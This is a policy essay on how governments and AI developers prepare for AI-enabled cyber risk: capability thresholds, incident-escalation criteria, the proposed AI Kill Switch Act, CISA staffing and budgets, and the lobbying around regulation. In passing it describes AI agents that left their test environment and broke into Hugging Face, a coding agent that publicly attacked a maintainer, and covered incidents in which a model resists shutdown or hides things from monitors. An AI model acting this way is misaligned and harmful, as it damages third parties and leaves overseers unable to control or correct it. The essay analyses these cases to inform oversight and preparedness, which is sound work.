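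OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level on 1 September 2026, the first of the company's models to reach that level. OpenAI began releasing it two days later but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's earlier policy, quoted in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper, would have stopped further development of a model that still rated "critical" after safeguards. The release doesn't clearly break that promise, because OpenAI rewrote the policy in 2025 and safeguards may reduce the remaining risk, though OpenAI itself judges whether they reduce it enough.

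Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said that the right threshold wasn't yet clear, and version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the category. Version 3.0 also weakened the company's pledge to pause development when its safeguards are inadequate, so that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky had suggested an "escape clause" for cases where a rival that ignores the rules is about to overtake a company that follows them. Anthropic's exception seems much broader. At most one company can be well ahead of all the others, so if every developer adopted the same exception, the pledge would bind at most one of them. A law that applied to every developer selling in a country would remove this excuse at home, though it wouldn't slow a foreign rival.

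Anterola and colleagues use two releases from April 2026 to show why thresholds matter. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, which triggered safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public anyway, which weakens the comparison as an argument for thresholds. A company can be careful without a threshold, but outsiders then can't predict when it will be careful or tell whether it has broken its word.

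Khlaaf and West (2025) object to companies setting these levels at all. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI laboratories and safety organisations have bypassed democracy by taking over decisions about how much risk society should accept. Their main concern is military AI, where they want developers to meet the established standards for safety-critical systems. Their objection also applies to cyber risk, since the people whose hospital might lose its computers have no say in how OpenAI defines its Critical level.

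### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum that would apply to every developer. To compare thresholds, they translate them into expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, they calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion. To keep the extra harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to

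$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

of what public access creates. The $1 billion comes from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, although the law means a single incident and the calculation covers a whole year.

The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves and call the results illustrative. The $500 billion figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would move the 1.5% to between 7.4% and 0.7%. They also leave out the benefits to defenders. They stand by their conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year across that whole range.

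About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware. Karnofsky warned that if-then commitments suit a few large disasters better than damage that builds up through many small incidents. If the estimate and the warning are both right, restricting the most capable models would leave much of this harm unaddressed, because criminals can write phishing messages with cheaper ones.

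Under the proposed minimum, which doesn't depend on the dollar figures, developers would have to strengthen their safeguards if a model completed The Last Ones at least once in a number of runs agreed beforehand, with 100 million tokens per run. Higher levels would apply to models that find flaws on their own and to those that break into hardened targets on their own. Models keep doing better with more tokens, so without a fixed number, a developer could avoid the requirement by running a shorter test.

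To avoid acting on a fluke, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This adds no protection, because the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval they use is above zero after a single success in any number of runs. One success in ten gives an interval from about 0.3% to 45%, and the rule would apply. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would work better, and would take three successes in ten runs.

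The paper is dated 20 July 2026. Three days later, CAISI and AISI published Kimi K3's single success, which would have crossed the proposed minimum. A government that had adopted the minimum would have had four days to act before the planned release of the weights, and it would have had no power over a company in China.

### Triggers for incidents

Capability thresholds can't cover everything, because an agent may act without authorisation before anyone has finished testing it. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) ask which incidents should lead a government to involve other countries. They reviewed AI laws and emergency rules in fields such as health, nuclear power and aviation, and reduced 27 possible criteria to eight. They arranged these in a flowchart that ends in escalation, an alert or no action.

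They then tried it on ten documented cases. Five led to escalation, including the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code. Two led to an alert. In one of these, a coding agent had publicly attacked a software maintainer who rejected its work. The other three led to no action. Ten cases are few, and the researchers admit that other people might have judged some of them differently, but the exercise revealed three weaknesses in existing rules:

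- Some rules wait for confirmed harm. A developer can see that someone has stolen its model but not what the thief does with it, so the report may come too late.
- Rules assess incidents one at a time and miss patterns, such as several small failures with the same cause.
- Some definitions follow legal language that officials can't apply quickly. One European category requires them to decide whether an incident infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights.

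Gomez and colleagues therefore want a few events to trigger escalation immediately, including the theft of a dangerous model's weights and an AI system's escape from its developer's control. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, explains that there is little time to intervene in these cases and that nobody sees the whole chain of events. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would presumably have qualified for immediate escalation. Under the flowchart, a near miss would also lead to an alert if it revealed a risk that other developers or countries share.

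### Powers to carry out the promise

A threshold achieves little if nobody has the legal power to act on it. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that improvising would take too long in an AI crisis, and recommends preparing tools for particular situations in advance. A forum post, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, recommends that governments define their emergency powers in advance and set up a technical channel with other countries, which they would use before publicly blaming anyone.

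The most detailed American proposal is Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would cover companies that offer others a model developed with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that model in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model and cut off users, and they would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

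The bill's draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The sponsors wrote it in response to a danger they expected, and the incident then drew attention to it. The U.S. Congress record dates the bill's introduction to 23 July, and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) connects it with OpenAI's disclosure a few days earlier.

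The kill switch bill from Reps. Lieu and Moran would let the government issue orders only after the secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, so a frightening test result would not be enough. Two accounts of the bill describe a broader power. Politico says that the government could act against models it considers too dangerous, and Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes orders against any system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

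Still, three of the four kinds of covered incident can occur without anyone being harmed: a model interferes with a shutdown instruction, conceals something from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that nobody intended. The fourth is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. The government could therefore stop an agent that did any of the first three things before it caused harm, but it would probably have to wait for serious damage before acting on misuse by criminals.

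The bill excludes structured testing, so it probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the bill defines red-teaming (in which testers deliberately provoke a model) as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left their environment. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

Anthropic published a rival proposal in June 2026, in the same week that Lutnick restricted its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company also wanted states to keep control over matters such as child safety. Quartz (2026) reported that it wanted existing state AI rules to stay in force until Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own plan. Anthropic's draft bill would require a court order and would cover harm above $1 billion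 or 50 casualties. Involving a judge would protect companies from officials with a grudge, and Anthropic had good reason to want that protection. But a court may be slow, and judges are more used to evidence of past events than to forecasts.

Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 2938, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system until its developer had met duties such as handing over details of its training. Officials wouldn't have to prove that the system was dangerous, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

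Governments also have older powers. Lutnick's export controls took effect within three days, though on a doubtful legal basis. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president control many transactions with foreigners after declaring an emergency. The threat must come largely from abroad, so the law is a poor fit for an AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency is happening or about to happen. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them.

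| Power | Who decides | Usable before harm? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland security secretary | Yes against a disobedient agent, but not on a test result alone | Excludes structured testing |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court | Probably, if a judge accepts the forecast | Speed |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Nobody needs to, since the ban is automatic | Yes | Covers only deployment |
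| Export controls | Commerce secretary | Yes, as in June 2026 | Covers only foreign access |
| 1977 emergency powers act | President | Yes | Needs a largely foreign threat |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | British ministers | Yes, if the emergency is close | 30 days |

### How a commitment can fail

Secret test questions make it harder for a developer to train a model to fail the test, but the developer could still submit a weaker version than the one it sells. Karnofsky wants experienced testers to have enough time to get the best performance out of a model. A public institute could also repeat the test on the released version. If the two results differed too much, the developer would have to explain why.

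Developers and governments can also move a threshold when a model gets close to it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people in 2020 would have written a commitment to pause if AI showed signs of deceiving its developers. It argues that this has since happened or nearly happened, without a pause. Nobody had promised to pause, so the example shows how easily people get used to a danger but doesn't show that a written commitment would fail. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that regulators set the acceptable level of risk and leave companies to work out which capabilities would exceed it. Officials would fix that level before estimating the risk of any particular release, so they couldn't adjust it to suit the result. A law could also prevent any change from applying to a model already under test.

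Some thresholds, however, should change over time. By July 2026 the leading American models completed The Last Ones in most of their runs, so a rule based on it would soon apply to nearly every new frontier model. A sunset clause, under which the rule expires after a year unless officials renew it, would force them to check annually whether the test still separates dangerous models from ordinary ones.

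No commitment can fully bind a president or a parliament, since whoever made the rule can usually repeal it. But a law can change what happens when they do nothing. Trump could delay his executive order simply by cancelling a ceremony. Under the hypothetical law, the restriction takes effect unless the minister stops it and publishes reasons. Having an independent director certify the result also makes it harder for the minister to claim there was no warning.

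A restriction can also be a mistake, as the one on Fable 5 may have been. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the secretary has five days to reply, and no reply counts as a refusal. The order stays in force meanwhile, so a hospital that relies on the model could lose it for a week over a misunderstanding. Graded responses would reduce the damage. Under the bill, the secretary must consider requiring that companies be able to slow a model down, switch off one capability or move users to an earlier version. If Lutnick had asked for one of these, defenders might have been able to continue most of the work they used Fable 5 for while Anthropic built its filter.

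None of these measures can recall an open-weight model. Karnofsky sees a case for committing never to publish the weights of a model that has crossed a tripwire, but he says that open models have large benefits and that some risks may not justify giving up those benefits. Such a commitment wouldn't bind a developer in another country.

For open-weight models, a government can commit to actions of its own. It could promise that once any such model completes a given cyber range, its agencies will install urgent patches within three days, disconnect machines that no longer receive updates and release emergency money to hospitals that can't afford to do the same. These steps need no cooperation from the developer, and they leave the hospitals with safer computers even if the alarm turns out to be false.

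## Do governments have the staff, money and defences to act early?

A government that promises to install urgent patches within three days needs people who can do it. In the United States, coordinating that work is largely CISA's job. The agency had about 3,300 employees in January 2025, but the latest count in June 2026 was 2,389, a fall of 28%, according to MeriTalk's *Mullin*. The real number was probably lower. Nick Andersen, the acting director, told Congress in March that staffing had dropped further during that year's shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

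Mark Amodei said the Homeland Security shutdown lasted 75 days, in *Amodei Remarks at FY27 Homeland Security Bill Subcommittee Markup*. It began in February, so the department still had no budget when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. During a shutdown, only about 900 CISA employees keep working, without pay, according to Federal News Network's *DHS officials warn about shutdown impacts* (2026). They may do only what is needed to protect life and property, so work stops on the rule that would put the 2022 incident reporting law into effect. Operators of critical infrastructure don't have to meet that law's 72-hour deadline until the rule is final, and CISA still hadn't finished it in February 2026, nearly four years after Congress passed the law.

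CISA is now trying to rehire. Doubleday reported in *CISA eyes plan for more than 300 new hires* that Andersen told staff on 23 March he had approval for 329 "mission critical" hires. On 9 June he expected to send about 180 job offers that month, according to MeriTalk. In September about 250 recruits were still waiting for security clearances, The Record reported. More than five months had passed since the approval, about as long as open-weight models now take to catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks. An agency that starts hiring when it is warned about a new AI capability may not have the new staff working before criminals can download a model that has it.

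The administration has sent mixed signals about how large it wants CISA to be. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said in June that he wanted to recruit about 600 people, which would take a year or more after a new director is confirmed. In its 2027 budget, the White House proposed cutting nearly 900 more positions, some of which were presumably already vacant.

Amodei, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee responsible for the department's budget, defends the cuts to CISA. He says the agency had strayed from the authority Congress gave it, and that the cuts removed duplicate contracts and positions. But CISA soon needed to fill 329 jobs that it called critical to its mission, which suggests that many of the people who left did not hold duplicate positions.

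### The 2027 budget

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its Homeland Security bill on 12 November. It would give CISA about $2.68 billion, according to MeriTalk, or $77 million more than in 2026. The 2026 budget had been $268 million below the previous year's, by the count of the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, so the Senate would restore

77 ÷ 268 ≈ 29%

of that cut. More than $60 million would pay for hiring, compared with $20 million in 2026. The proposal would also keep a cybersecurity adviser for every state and territory, and spend at least $5 million on AI-enabled testing of civilian agencies' defences.

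More money doesn't guarantee more staff. CyberScoop reported that appropriators told CISA in the 2026 budget to keep enough staff to carry out its duties. The agency still shrank during the shutdown that followed.

The bodies that test models started with much less. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, under 0.4% of what the Senate now proposes for CISA. Britain gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became AISI. The European Commission said in 2024 that its AI Office would have more than 140 staff, whose work would cover much more than cyber risk. These starting figures cover different periods and duties, so they don't show which body is best equipped today. They do suggest that testing costs much less than defence, since a small team can show that a model breaks into networks but thousands of organisations have to repair those networks.

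### Pay, clearances, computing power and divided authority

Few people can assess a frontier model's hacking skills, and governments must compete with AI companies to hire them. The ordinary American civil service pay scale ends a little below $200,000 a year, while leading developers offer experienced researchers several times as much. A House bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would have CISA run a pilot scheme to bring in specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The scheme could get experts into government quickly, but it would need rules to stop specialists who plan to return to an AI company from judging that company's models.

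Security clearances also delay people who have already accepted the job. CISA could let recruits start sooner by giving them work that involves no secrets, such as helping a water company find its outdated machines. This is harder for the American model reviews, because the process for measuring cyber capabilities is classified.

Computing power matters less for testing than one might expect. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's hardest range cost a median of $168 each, so ten attempts by each of 20 models would cost about

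10 × 20 × $168 ≈ $34,000

at that price. The experts who design the range and check the results cost far more. Computing power is a more serious limit when thousands of defenders want to use a large model at once, as the White House reportedly feared in the spring.

Washington also divides authority among the NSA, CAISI, CISA and the Treasury, and funds them through different bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* covers the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. The Homeland Security bill funds CISA, the Financial Services bill funds the Treasury, and the Defense bill funds the NSA. A senator who wanted to move $20 million from repairing networks to testing models would have to change two bills written by different subcommittees.

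Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) argue in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* that such delays are built into government. Budgets follow an annual cycle, purchasing rules slow the acquisition of security tools, and civil service rules make it hard to move or retrain staff. They also say that public bodies sized their security teams for the number of attacks before AI, and cite a survey in which 66% of security teams couldn't keep up with their alerts. They haven't yet tested their conceptual account through interviews or case studies, but it fits the American budget well. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October, six weeks before the Senate committee released its Homeland Security bill, so a warning from April 2026 may not bring CISA any new money until 2027.

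Other governments have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most had set up suitable institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at checking whether companies comply. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relies on public documents, so it may miss secret preparations and count plans that exist only on paper. Britain also looked well prepared for a pandemic on paper before COVID-19.

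### Working out what a government must be able to do

Extra staff help only if they can do what a crisis requires. Mengesha and colleagues propose using capability-based planning to identify the abilities needed without predicting which crisis will happen. Armed forces and civil defence agencies already use this approach.

The planner starts with a varied set of scenarios. For AI-enabled cyber risk, Mengesha and colleagues vary three features: whether someone intends the harm, whether a few actors or many have the capability, and whether the AI acts by itself or a person approves each important step. Each feature has two possible values, which gives

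2 × 2 × 2 = 8

combinations. Filling every combination stops planners from choosing only the scenarios that already worry them. The US government once based a list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, and 12 of them were about terrorism.

The planner then lists capabilities, each with an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". A rater compares every capability with every scenario, asking three yes-or-no questions and giving two scores. The table uses invented ratings to show how this might work for an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory and breaks into hospital networks.

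| Question | Cut off the agent's computing power | Put one agency in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes | Yes |
| Could a competent government improvise it in time? | No | Yes |
| Would the response fail without it? | Yes | No |
| Effectiveness, from 1 to 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Harm or cost to others, from 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 |

In this example, the government has to arrange in advance for the power to cut off computing, perhaps through contracts with cloud companies or a new law. It could choose a lead agency later, but choosing one now would cost almost nothing.

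Governments can then apply different rules to the same ratings. Under a "no-regret" rule, they choose capabilities that help at least moderately without doing severe harm, and both capabilities in the table qualify. Under a stricter rule, they choose only those that would change the course of the crisis, and only cutting off the computing power qualifies. Mengesha and colleagues found a similar contrast in their pilot. Mobilising institutions ranked at or near the top under most rules, but it qualified in only 4% of scenarios under the strict rule. Containing a deployed model qualified in 32%, more than any other capability.

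In the pilot, the gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise was 36% for cyber risk and 62% for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments can draw on existing institutions, such as incident response teams, in a cyber crisis. The break-ins of summer 2026 were partly a cyber incident and partly a loss of control, because the agents did the damage through hacking but nobody had told them to attack those targets. A good incident response team would help with the intrusion but not necessarily with stopping the agent.

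Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. If a government needs 12 capabilities and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that they all work is

0.9¹² ≈ 28%.

A minister could therefore receive good reports from nearly every department and still be badly unprepared.

The percentages are only illustrative. The researchers did the rating themselves, covered 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, and had at most two ratings for each. Rating all 65 capabilities against all 28 scenarios would take a single rater 1,820 comparisons. The researchers also didn't rate how severe the cyber scenarios were. Most importantly for CISA, they assumed a generally competent government and didn't check whether a particular one has the staff. The 36% gap could be much larger at an agency that has lost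 over a quarter of its workforce.

### What Britain's risk assessment leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues developed their method partly because they think Britain's National Security Risk Assessment misses the most unusual AI dangers. The assessment ranks risks by their impact and officials' estimates of their likelihood. It leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with less than a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. It also treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

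The likelihood limit probably makes little difference for AI-enabled cyber risk, since attacks as serious as WannaCry happen far more often than once in 100,000 years. The two-year limit matters more because a hospital trust may need longer than that to replace its old systems. If it waits until the danger is less than two years away, it may not finish in time. Treating AI as a chronic risk could also leave nobody responsible for a sudden emergency, such as an AI agent escaping outside working hours.

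Britain's National Capabilities Assessment could also help. It examines how well the government could respond to an emergency, whatever the cause. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team tried to find weaknesses in its conclusions. The Cabinet Office led the assessment, but nobody has the job of working out which extra capabilities AI would require. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking which contacts with developers, suppliers and allies would work in an emergency.

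*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines whether the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three dangers: a system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Mengesha and colleagues criticise such work for examining one class of threat in depth. That seems unfair to a paper that covers three, though three scenarios are still far fewer than 28. The paper also describes an earlier government, before the cuts at CISA and the June 2026 order.

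The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework examines the whole country. Gandhi and colleagues divide its indicators into three groups:

- vulnerability, meaning conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services;
- coping capacity, meaning what the country can use immediately after a shock, such as security professionals and incident response teams;
- adaptive capacity, meaning longer-term measures such as training more specialists and protecting critical infrastructure.

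A government could do well on one part of the framework and badly on another. For example, moving every benefit payment online would make a country more vulnerable, even if its response teams were excellent. The researchers tried the framework on Australia and concluded that its government agencies could follow good cybersecurity practice more closely. The framework describes a country at only one point in time, and nobody has established how much weight each indicator deserves. It also doesn't set out who should do what during an attack, so it complements capability-based planning rather than replacing it.

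### Repairs that help even after a false alarm

Some preparations are worthwhile even if a warning about AI proves wrong, because governments already have so many weak systems. Jonathon Ellison, the NCSC's director for national resilience, said in August that the more immediate problem for many organisations was the large number of known weaknesses in their networks after years of underinvestment, according to Nextgov's *AI advances are pushing governments to treat cyberattacks as routine*. Repairing those weaknesses protects against ordinary criminals as well as AI agents, so politicians can defend the cost without showing that the AI warning was right.

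The British pilots that scan government systems with frontier models are the best example with a measured result. It's encouraging that their count of more than a thousand vulnerabilities includes repairs, since a government can easily find flaws and never fix them. To show how much safer the systems became, officials would also have to publish repair times and the number of flaws left open.

Finding flaws faster reduces the number of open flaws only if repairs keep up:

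backlog = starting backlog + months × (flaws found per month − flaws fixed per month).

Suppose an agency has 100 open flaws, and finds and fixes 50 a month. The backlog stays at 100, and a new flaw waits about two months. The agency then buys an AI tool that finds 200 flaws a month, and its staff, with some help from AI, manage to fix 80. After six months the backlog is

100 + 6 × (200 − 80) = 820,

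and a flaw that joins the end of the queue will wait about ten months.

The agency may still be safer. If one flaw in ten is serious, the tool finds 20 serious flaws a month, compared with the five the staff used to find. The staff can fix all 20 first, including the 15 that used to stay open because nobody knew about them. The growing backlog then consists of minor flaws.

This works only if staff can tell which flaws are serious, and checking takes time that they could spend on repairs. Outside firms agreed with Mythos Preview's high or critical ratings for only 62% of the flaws they examined. Minor flaws can also become dangerous when an attacker combines several of them. An agency that buys a scanning tool should therefore also pay for people to check and repair the flaws the tool finds, and slow the scanning if the queue of serious flaws grows.

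### Early access and a shared list of flaws

Giving defenders a model before the public gets it helps to the extent that they finish repairs before attackers catch up. Mozilla repaired Firefox quickly, but by late May open-source maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Developers and officials choosing trusted partners under Trump's June order could favour those that repair software fast, and could give unpaid maintainers money or engineers along with the model.

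The clearinghouse that the same order created could reduce the maintainers' work by merging duplicate reports. If ten companies scanned the same software library with similar models and each reported the same 50 flaws, the maintainer would receive 50 reports instead of 500. The clearinghouse could also confirm the flaws before passing them on, so that volunteers don't waste time on false alarms.

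In July the administration announced the Gold Eagle Initiative, which uses frontier AI to help government and companies share information about threats and repairs, according to the National Law Review. Organisations also need shorter lists of advice. According to the same article, guidance from the United States and its allies in May contained 122 best practices and 18 prerequisites, and the allies reduced their advice to five areas a month later. The best measure of the clearinghouse or Gold Eagle would be how much sooner serious flaws get repaired, because flaws can remain unrepaired even after thousands of warnings are shared.

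### Replacing old systems

Some machines can't receive patches because their makers no longer support them. Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, said governments won't have a "patch army" to fix every vulnerable system for every organisation. Owners, including governments, will have to replace many of these systems themselves.

The US has had a fund for this since 2017, the Technology Modernization Fund. It has invested more than $1.1 billion in 74 projects at 34 agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. That is about $15 million per project, and both chambers' proposals for 2027 would add $5 million, about a third of that. Agencies repay some of the money, so the fund can spend more than Congress adds, but its income has been erratic. Congress gave it $1 billion in 2021 and took back $100 million in 2024.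 The White House wants to let agencies transfer up to $100 million a year of unused money into the fund, which would add far more than the $5 million if agencies had money to spare.

Replacing a system can also take much longer and cost far more than planned. The Department of Veterans Affairs is replacing its health records system, mainly for reasons other than security. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Propose $10.4B for VA IT, EHR Modernization* reports that in August the department raised the limit on its contract from about $10 billion to nearly $27 billion, and that the completion date has moved from 2028 to 2031. The cost rose partly because the new system had to connect to 164 other systems, not the 57 originally planned. A government that starts replacing a large system after a capability warning will almost certainly finish too late to be protected from the threat it was warned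 about. In the meantime, it can take the old machines off the internet, restrict who can reach them and keep offline copies of the data.

### Practising for a successful attack

Michael Duffy, the US government's acting chief information security officer, said in August that most federal cyber policies of the past decade followed a crisis. He wants agencies to plan how they would keep working during an attack. Exercises are a cheap way to start, and CISA has already held one on an attack involving AI. But an exercise doesn't fix anything by itself, and the Pentagon took two years after its 1997 exercise to get a task force fully running. Officials should therefore end each exercise with a short list of changes, a named person responsible for each, and a date for a second exercise to check that the changes were made.

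Canada is planning how to cope if an attack succeeds. Under "Minimum Viable Canada", officials are deciding which basic services the government should preserve during an extreme disruption, such as losing the internet for three months. A hospital might need paper records and a pharmacy that can dispense drugs without a central database. These preparations would also help after a flood or a long power cut, and a hospital can test them for a day without waiting for new staff, a security clearance or new legislation.

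## Who presses for early action on AI, and who resists it?

Plans to test, delay or restrict AI models affect developers' profits, investors' savings and the powers of agencies and legislators, so they meet far more resistance than a hospital practising for a day without its computers, which few people object to. Nearly everyone in this dispute gives a public reason for their position and also has something to gain or lose. Their arguments may still be right, but their stake is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't have one.

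### Developers that now ask for regulation

In early 2025, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that leading AI companies had stopped asking for regulation and now wanted policies that would help them grow and beat China. OpenAI changed direction again on 9 September 2026, eight weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called for Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules, based on what models can do, before it adjourned in December.

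Lehane argued that voluntary promises were no longer enough because AI was starting to speed up its own development. He also wanted to require companies to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose systems their models break into during development or testing. That requirement would cover the Hugging Face break-in, which many existing reporting rules probably miss. On the same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

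Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding rules in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that the company had earlier supported only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He thought Mythos Preview had removed that doubt for cyber risk. He now wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

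By September, Amodei (2026) was also arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his steps: outside evaluators working permanently inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually agreements with other governments. He warned that within six to twelve months, or by September 2027 at the latest, AI agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

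Amodei still opposes a pause. In a sequel published on 30 November, he called one "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making very advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

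Employees also put pressure on their companies. In July, staff at AI laboratories signed a letter asking for ways to "pace" development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that most signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause. He also said that the companies wanted the option to slow down later, with outside support.

Meta has different interests because it has built much of its AI strategy on open-weight models. A rule that makes developers responsible for what others do with a model is much harder to meet when anyone can download and change the model. Meta made roughly this argument against a California bill in 2024, and the next year it set up a political group to support state candidates who favour light regulation. OpenAI now partly agrees with Meta on open-weight models. OpenAI's Lehane wrote that safety rules for frontier models shouldn't become restrictions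 on open weights "by another name".

### What a company gains from being regulated

A developer may want a law because it can't afford to be careful alone. Suppose two developers are each considering an extra month of testing. The month costs a developer $300 million in delayed sales. It also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $200 million to each company, since a disaster at one would damage both. A developer that tests alone is worse off by

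$300 million − $200 million = $100 million.

If both test, each is better off by

2 × $200 million − $300 million = $100 million.

But a developer does better still, by $200 million, if only its rival tests. Neither will test voluntarily if it considers only its own profit, although both would gain from a law requiring testing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies could try to agree among themselves, but Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

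Regulation can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 5% at one with $100 million. NDTV reported that critics close to the White House accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would protect their dominance in this way.

Both companies say they would exempt small developers. Lehane wants the rules to apply only to a "handful" of well-funded laboratories. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposal covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also meet a size threshold, such as more than $500 million in AI revenue. These exemptions answer much of the criticism, but startups dispute whether revenue thresholds would spare them the cost, according to Lawfare. A company that has just grown past the threshold would also carry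 the heaviest burden relative to its income.

Both developers are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Clear rules might reassure investors who remember how Anthropic lost two products overnight in June, but this motive is an inference, since neither company has given it as a reason. The strongest evidence that OpenAI is sincere is its support for state laws that it used to oppose and that will cost it money. Still, a company can support regulation in general and then weaken each bill in negotiations, so OpenAI's comments on the text of the federal bills will be a better test.

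### The veto of SB 1047

California came close to regulating frontier models two years before the 2026 incidents. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers to submit safety plans for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

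OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz publicly opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the most common complaint about the computing threshold was nearly the opposite, that the law would cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper. Wiener had tried to address that complaint by also requiring that a model cost at least $100 million, which narrowed the bill and left it more open to Newsom's objection.

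The companies' lobbying is documented, and Newsom had said publicly that the bill might have a "chilling effect" on the industry. Nobody has shown that the lobbying decided the outcome. Most of the leading AI companies are based in California, so Newsom had reason to worry about jobs and tax revenue even if none of them had lobbied him.

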